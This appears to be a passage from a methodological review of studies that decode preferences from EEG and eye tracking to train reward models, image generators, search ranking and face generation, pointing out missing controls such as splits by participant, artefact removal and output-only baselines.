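| Text and EEG | 82.9% | 81.6% |
| Text and random noise | 75.4% | 77.4% |

The first model scored 33 points above chance with text and EEG together, and 29 points above chance with text alone. The text-only score is unsurprising, because the words of a review usually reveal whether it is positive. Harada and Oseki give no figure for EEG alone, so readers can't tell from the table how far above chance it would score.

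EEG improves on text alone by 2.5 to 3.6 points. The gain looks larger when compared with noise, but a model with only a few hundred training sentences can overfit random numbers. Real EEG also differs from noise in ways unrelated to sentiment. The measurements depend on where the reader was looking, so they may partly reflect which words the reader skipped or lingered on. EEG recorded during a different sentence, or eye movements alone, would be a fairer control.

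Harada and Oseki split the data by sentence, so the test sentences were new, but they describe no split by reader. The test produced 3,640 pairs, which matches ten folds of 14 positive and 26 other sentences each, with every pair counted once. Separate entries for each reader would give up to 12 times as many pairs, so Harada and Oseki apparently combined the readers' recordings in some way. If they did, the labels could not differ from one reader to another.

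They then used the decoded labels to train GPT-2-large, a small language model from 2019, to write positive reviews. It learned to sound positive about as well as copies trained on human ratings or on labels from the text alone, which they call AI feedback. All three copies learned from the same 506 pairs. If the decoder's overall accuracy holds for these pairs, adding EEG corrected about 18 labels, probably too few to make a visible difference to the trained model.

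Nor did the experiment save any labelling, since the decoder learned from nine labelled sentences for every one it decoded.

The trained model also illustrates a problem with using sentiment as the label. Its prompt was the opening of a scathing review, which questioned whether anyone needs a 77-minute film to explain something obvious. The model generated "Absolutely!" and then praise for what followed, which a reader who wanted an honest review would be unlikely to prefer.

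### Satisfied or unsatisfied with a picture

Zhang and colleagues collected opinions of generated pictures from ten healthy participants, who each looked at 130 pictures. Some prompts had requirements that anyone could check, such as the number of objects, and others were matters of taste. Participants saw the prompt for five seconds, then the prompt and picture together for three, and then answered "satisfied" or "unsatisfied".

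The pretrained EEG model LaBraM decoded the answer with 80.7% accuracy, compared with 77.9% for a support vector machine and 70.2% for the small network EEGNet. The classes were balanced, so guessing would give 50%. The pictures appeared in random order, so slow drift is unlikely to explain these results.

These figures are impressive for two seconds of EEG, but the test was easier than real annotation would be. Participants rated every picture twice in a row, and the researchers dropped trials with inconsistent ratings, arguing that an undecided person does not produce a clear brain response. That may be true, but a developer with a good generator needs labels for exactly the pictures that leave people undecided, and a decoder has to produce an output for them.

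Accuracy on new people is also unknown. Zhang and colleagues mention folds but don't say whether they were split by participant. They acknowledge that performance "without subject-specific calibration is still limited", but give no figure. The 80.7% was therefore probably measured on people whose labelled recordings were also in the training data.

Another problem is that the decoder received the EEG from 2.3 to 0.3 seconds before the button press, so what people saw during that window may depend on how quickly they answered. Suppose the answer screen replaces the picture after three seconds. The window would fall almost entirely on the picture if someone answered half a second later, but mostly on the answer screen if they took two seconds. If people accepted good pictures faster than they rejected bad ones, a decoder could predict their answers by learning to tell the two screens apart.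 Testing a decoder that received only the response time would show how much this matters.

If people used one key for "satisfied" and another for "unsatisfied", the decoder may also have detected preparation for the key press, which begins in the brain well before the finger moves. Two of the study's results count against this explanation. Accuracy was highest between two seconds and one second before the press, and removing the central electrodes, which lie over the motor areas, lowered it least. Swapping the keys halfway through would have settled whether the decoder relied on movement preparation.

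Removing the frontal electrodes lowered accuracy most, to 75.9%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of evaluation in the prefrontal cortex, but these electrodes are also close to the muscles of the forehead and eyes. LaBraM received frequencies from 0.1 to 75 Hz, which include both slow eye movements and muscle activity, and Zhang and colleagues describe no step for removing either. Slow eye movements can't be the whole explanation, since the support vector machine did nearly as well with only 8 to 45 Hz. The researchers also recorded from electrodes around the eyes but discarded those channels. Training a decoder on those channels alone would be an easy control for eye activity.

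The most important missing comparison is with software that receives the prompt and the picture but no EEG. Zhang and colleagues could have used the VQA score for this, since they already used it to evaluate their pictures. The score is the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether a picture matches its description. They do not report how well it predicted the participants' answers, though it might do so quite well for a prompt that asks for seven ice cubes and three coins.

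### Would the pictures have improved anyway?

Zhang and colleagues used the decoder to steer image generators without retraining them. When the decoder returned "unsatisfied", a vision-language model criticised the picture and rewrote the prompt, and the generator produced a new picture, up to five times. The EEG determined only whether to continue, while the changes came from the vision-language model, based on the prompt and the picture.

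Five people judged the pictures from seven generators. Between the first picture and the final one, the share judged satisfactory rose from 65% to 92% for GPT-4o's image generator, from 58% to 95% for Seedream 4.0, and from 3% to 28% for the older Stable Diffusion XL. These gains combine the benefits of the EEG and of the extra attempts.

To distinguish the two, suppose that 60% of first pictures are satisfactory, each rewrite fixes an unsatisfactory picture 40% of the time, and rewriting never spoils a satisfactory one.

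| When to rewrite | Satisfactory in the end |
|---|---|
| Never | 60% |
| After a coin toss | 71% |
| When a decoder with 80% accuracy returns "unsatisfied" | 84% |
| Always, five times | 97% |

The decoder does better than a coin flip, so it contributes something. Always rewriting does better still, because the decoder sometimes stops at a bad picture. A decoder would be more useful if rewriting often spoiled good pictures, or if each attempt took a lot of time or computing. The researchers could have measured how useful the decoder is by rewriting every picture five times, and by rewriting at random as often as the decoder did.

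They argue that the EEG helped more than a random restart would have, because ratings rose steadily over the five rounds. Ratings would also rise steadily if a capable model kept correcting faults without any EEG.

The Seedream 4.0 result is hard to reconcile with a decoder that is right 80% of the time. With that model, 42% of the first pictures were unsatisfactory, but only 5% of the final ones were. Any bad first picture that the decoder accepts stays bad, so the decoder would have had to catch about 89% of the bad first pictures even if every rewrite had worked on the first try. The decoder may have done better in this part of the study than in the main test, or something else may have contributed to the improvement.

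The button press is also a practical obstacle for the people this system is meant to help. It determined which two seconds of EEG the decoder was trained on, but someone with advanced amyotrophic lateral sclerosis can't press a button. The decoder would instead have to find the right moment from when the picture appeared, which is difficult because people take different amounts of time to decide.

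### Adding EEG to an existing reward model

*VLFEEDBACK-EEG*, a 2026 dataset, comes closest to ordinary reward modelling. Researchers recorded EEG from 21 people as they compared pairs of answers that vision-language models gave to questions about pictures. The pairs came from VLFeedback, a collection with AI-generated preference labels.

The researchers combined the EEG with pretrained reward models. Real EEG worked better than noise, but the combination did not beat the reward models alone. The picture study lacks a comparison with reward models alone. To beat noise, the EEG only has to be related to the choice in some way, for instance through eye movements or reading time. To be useful, it must also add information that the reward model could not get from the answers.

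The result may be negative because the EEG contains no information that the reward models lack, because 21 people's recordings were too little data to extract the small amount it does contain, or because the method of combining the two was poor. The researchers describe the work as exploratory.

The EEG was also more closely related to people's own choices than to the AI-generated labels. This is encouraging because the signal could reflect the viewer's opinion, but it could also reflect the viewer getting ready to answer, since people prepare their own choice and not the AI's. Recording EEG while people look at a pair, before they know which key means which answer, would help separate the two explanations.

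### Web search, where the system does not know the task

EEG has added more in web search, under conditions that show when it might be useful. In *Relevance Feedback with Brain Signals*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2023) gave 21 people short queries such as "prophet" or "tea", each with a specific task. Given "prophet", one person might look for a film and another for information about Islam. The participants viewed the search results one at a time and later rated each one's relevance.

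Participants could not click on a result for the first two seconds, and the decoder used only those two seconds, which largely keeps the click out of the recording. The researchers also tested in chronological order, training each personal decoder only on searches the person had already finished, as a real system would have to.

For the short summaries on the results page, a decoder trained on other people reached an AUC of 0.60 and a personal decoder 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing. For the web pages behind them, the general decoder reached 0.67 and the personal one 0.69. During a person's first 100 examples, the general decoder did better, at 0.63 against 0.58, so the system started with it and switched to the personal one later. The general decoder's results are among the better ones for new people in this report. However, different participants often had the same queries and tasks, and the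 researchers do not say that they kept the search results a test person saw out of the general decoder's training data.

They then used the decoded relevance to reorder search results. The table gives the normalised discounted cumulative gain for the top ten results, which is higher when relevant results come first and equals 1 for a perfect order.

| Information used | Results not yet seen | Results already seen |
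|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.321 | 0.561 |
| Text and EEG | 0.337 | 0.697 |
| Text and clicks | 0.369 | 0.716 |
| Text, clicks and EEG | 0.375 | 0.769 |

For results that a person had already looked at, EEG did almost as well as clicks, and the two together did clearly better than either alone. This is partly because about 22% of the clicks led to pages that the participants then rated as irrelevant, and the EEG recorded while they viewed those pages could correct for those clicks.

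For results that the person had not yet seen, EEG improved on text and clicks by only 1.5%. Ye and colleagues raised this to 8.8% by adjusting the weight of each signal to the situation. The benefit was greatest before the first click, and with fixed weights it was no longer significant after that click. This second test, on unseen results, resembles a reward model's task, because a reward model also has to score outputs that nobody has looked at.

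EEG could help here because the text model received the query but not the task. The query "prophet" did not show whether the person wanted the film, but a participant's EEG response to the first few results gave some indication. A reward model usually receives the full request, so EEG can add less, though the designer may still have wishes for her poster that she did not write down. Giving the text model the task description would show how much of the benefit remains. In a real product, asking the user one question might work as well.

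As in the picture study, activity outside the brain could have contributed. The researchers skipped the usual step for removing eye and muscle activity so that the system could run in real time. The largest difference between relevant and irrelevant results was in the alpha band at an electrode in the middle of the forehead.

An earlier study by the same group, *Brain Topography Adaptive Network for Satisfaction Modeling in Interactive Information Access System* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2022), trained a recommender on decoded labels. They decoded satisfaction with search results and with video segments, and their network reached an AUC of about 0.83 on both. They tested it only on people it had been trained on. They also split the video segments at random, so neighbouring segments of the same video could appear in both the training and test data.

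The recommender predicted how people would rate other video segments. Trained only on decoded labels, it did about as well as when trained on 30% to 40% of the true labels. However, the decoder had itself learned from 90% of each person's true labels in every fold. The experiment shows that a recommender can learn from noisy labels of this kind. If the decoder had learned from a small number of labels, or from other people's, the result would also show that decoding reduces the number of labels each person has to give.

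### Generating a face from brain responses

Face generation offers a better example of how to test the final output. Michiel Spapé and colleagues at the University of Helsinki (2021) showed 30 people artificial faces and used their EEG to identify the ones each person found attractive. Software combined the features of those faces into a new face for each person. In a double-blind test against control faces, the new faces matched people's preferences more than 80% of the time.

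The participants judged newly generated pictures without knowing which ones the EEG had produced, so the result can't be explained by the generator getting more attempts. But the researchers had asked them to concentrate on the attractive faces, which takes about as much deliberate effort as clicking on them, so the interface is closer to reactive than passive.

Many people also agree about which faces are attractive, so the most informative test of a personal reward model would compare the face generated from someone's own EEG with one generated from another participant's.

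In a study from the same university, Davis (2023) recorded EEG from 31 people looking at images and found that their brain responses contained information about what the group preferred, even when the viewer reported no such preference. EEG may reveal preferences that people do not report, or popular images may share a feature, such as a striking subject, that produces a similar response in everyone. In either case, a developer who wanted the group's opinion could use this signal.

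*MindPilot* uses EEG as feedback to adjust generated pictures until they produce a desired brain response, without considering preference. That goal is reasonable for brain research, but people may not want the resulting pictures.

### Watching the eyes instead

An eye tracker is much easier to use than an electrode cap, and gaze decoders already work on people they were not trained on. In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) showed 30 people a prompt with two generated images side by side and asked them to choose one. Each person made 60 choices. The researchers removed images with severe faults, so the differences were fairly subtle.

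Using all gaze measurements, the classifier predicted the choices of participants it had not been trained on with 75% accuracy. Using only where the person looked last, it reached 76%. Without the last glance, accuracy was 68%, with a 95% interval from 61% to 74%. By the previous section's formula, about eight labels with 68% accuracy would replace one click.

All the participants saw the same 150 pairs of pictures, but this is less of a concern here than with EEG decoders, which can recognize clips. The classifier received only measurements such as how long and how often the person looked at each side, and the software randomly chose which picture appeared on the left.

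In this experiment, though, people chose between two pictures by pressing a key. They divided their gaze evenly until about a second before the press, then looked more at the picture they chose. Their gaze might not shift this way if they had no choice to make, and when they do make one, the key press is a better label than the gaze. Overall, people looked at the chosen picture for 2.30 seconds and at the other for 2.13, which is a small difference to base a label on.

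Gaze may be more useful for judging how reliable a click is. The number of times people looked back and forth between the pictures distinguished confident choices from uncertain ones with 66% accuracy, compared with 58% for response time and 55% for always giving the more common answer. A developer could give uncertain choices less weight in training. Using gaze this way would take almost no extra effort from the annotator, although a developer could also ask for a confidence rating.

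For text, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (*OASST-ETC Dataset*, 2025) recorded the eye movements of 24 people evaluating chatbot answers and found that they read preferred and non-preferred answers differently. Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (*Seeing Eye to AI*, 2025) built a reward model that includes gaze data. But the gaze data is synthetic, as another model predicts from the text how a person would read it.

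Synthetic gaze depends only on the text, which the reward model already receives, so it can't add information about a particular annotator. It may still help by pointing the model to words that readers tend to dwell on, but that benefit would come from knowledge about readers in general. The brain responses predicted from the road scene in the driving study have the same limitation.

*Improving Vision-LLMs with Human Cognitive Signals* (Lopez Cardona, Abadal and Arapakis) proposes recording annotators' gaze while they label preferences and comparing it with synthetic gaze. This comparison would show whether real gaze is worth recording.

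*Studying the link between human preference alignment and neural alignment in LLMs* (Masias, 2026) describes fine-tuning language models so that their internal activity better matches recordings of people's brains as they process language. In preliminary results, the tuned models showed small but consistent gains on preference benchmarks. This method doesn't decode preferences from the recordings, so it avoids the problem of making a decoder work on new annotators. Tuning the same models towards recordings matched with the wrong sentences would show whether the brain data caused the gains.

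### The comparison that is still missing

The table lists the four studies whose tests are described in most detail. The last column shows whether the researchers compared their decoder with a model that receives only the output.

| Study | New people | New outputs | Output-only comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harada and Oseki | No split by reader described | Yes | Yes, but the labels were sentiment |
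| Zhang and colleagues | No figure given | Not clearly described | No |
| Ye and colleagues, search ranking | Yes, with lower accuracy on summaries | Yes for the personal decoder | Yes, but the text model did not know the task |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues | Yes | No | No |

A convincing study would combine all three. It would record people who compare pairs of outputs and then click on the one they prefer. It would hold out some people and some outputs together, and train one reward model on the request and the outputs and another on the same material plus the signals. The result of interest is

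gain = accuracy with outputs and signals − accuracy with outputs alone,

measured against the clicks of new people on new outputs. If the output-only model is right 72% of the time, a combined model has to do better than 72%. An EEG decoder that scores 65% by itself might or might not help, depending on whether it is right about the pairs that the other model gets wrong.

Swapping EEG recordings between viewers would help show whether a gain comes from information about the viewer or about the pictures. Suppose the designer and her colleague look at the same two pictures of foxes and choose different ones. If her EEG is replaced with his and the prediction changes to his choice, the decoder is using information about the viewer. If the prediction stays the same, the decoder is probably responding to the pictures. Other decoders, trained on response time, gaze or facial muscle activity alone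 from the same recordings, could test simpler explanations.

A study that trains or steers a generator also needs controls for that step. One copy of the generator should learn from the decoded labels and another from the same number of labels produced without EEG. New people should then compare the outputs without knowing which copy produced them. In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, the obvious control would replace the predicted brain response with an ordinary measure of danger, much as McDuff and Kapoor replaced the predicted pulse with the distance to the nearest wall. The driving study calculated such a measure, the time until a collision, and trained the driving agent to predict it, but did not use it as a reward in place of the brain response.

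Some of these tests need no new recordings, because ZuCo, the search data and *VLFEEDBACK-EEG* are all public. Anyone could train the film-review decoder on ZuCo's EEG alone, or on EEG from the wrong sentence. *VLFEEDBACK-EEG* already has the pairs of generated answers, people's own choices between them, and baseline reward models that the first test requires.
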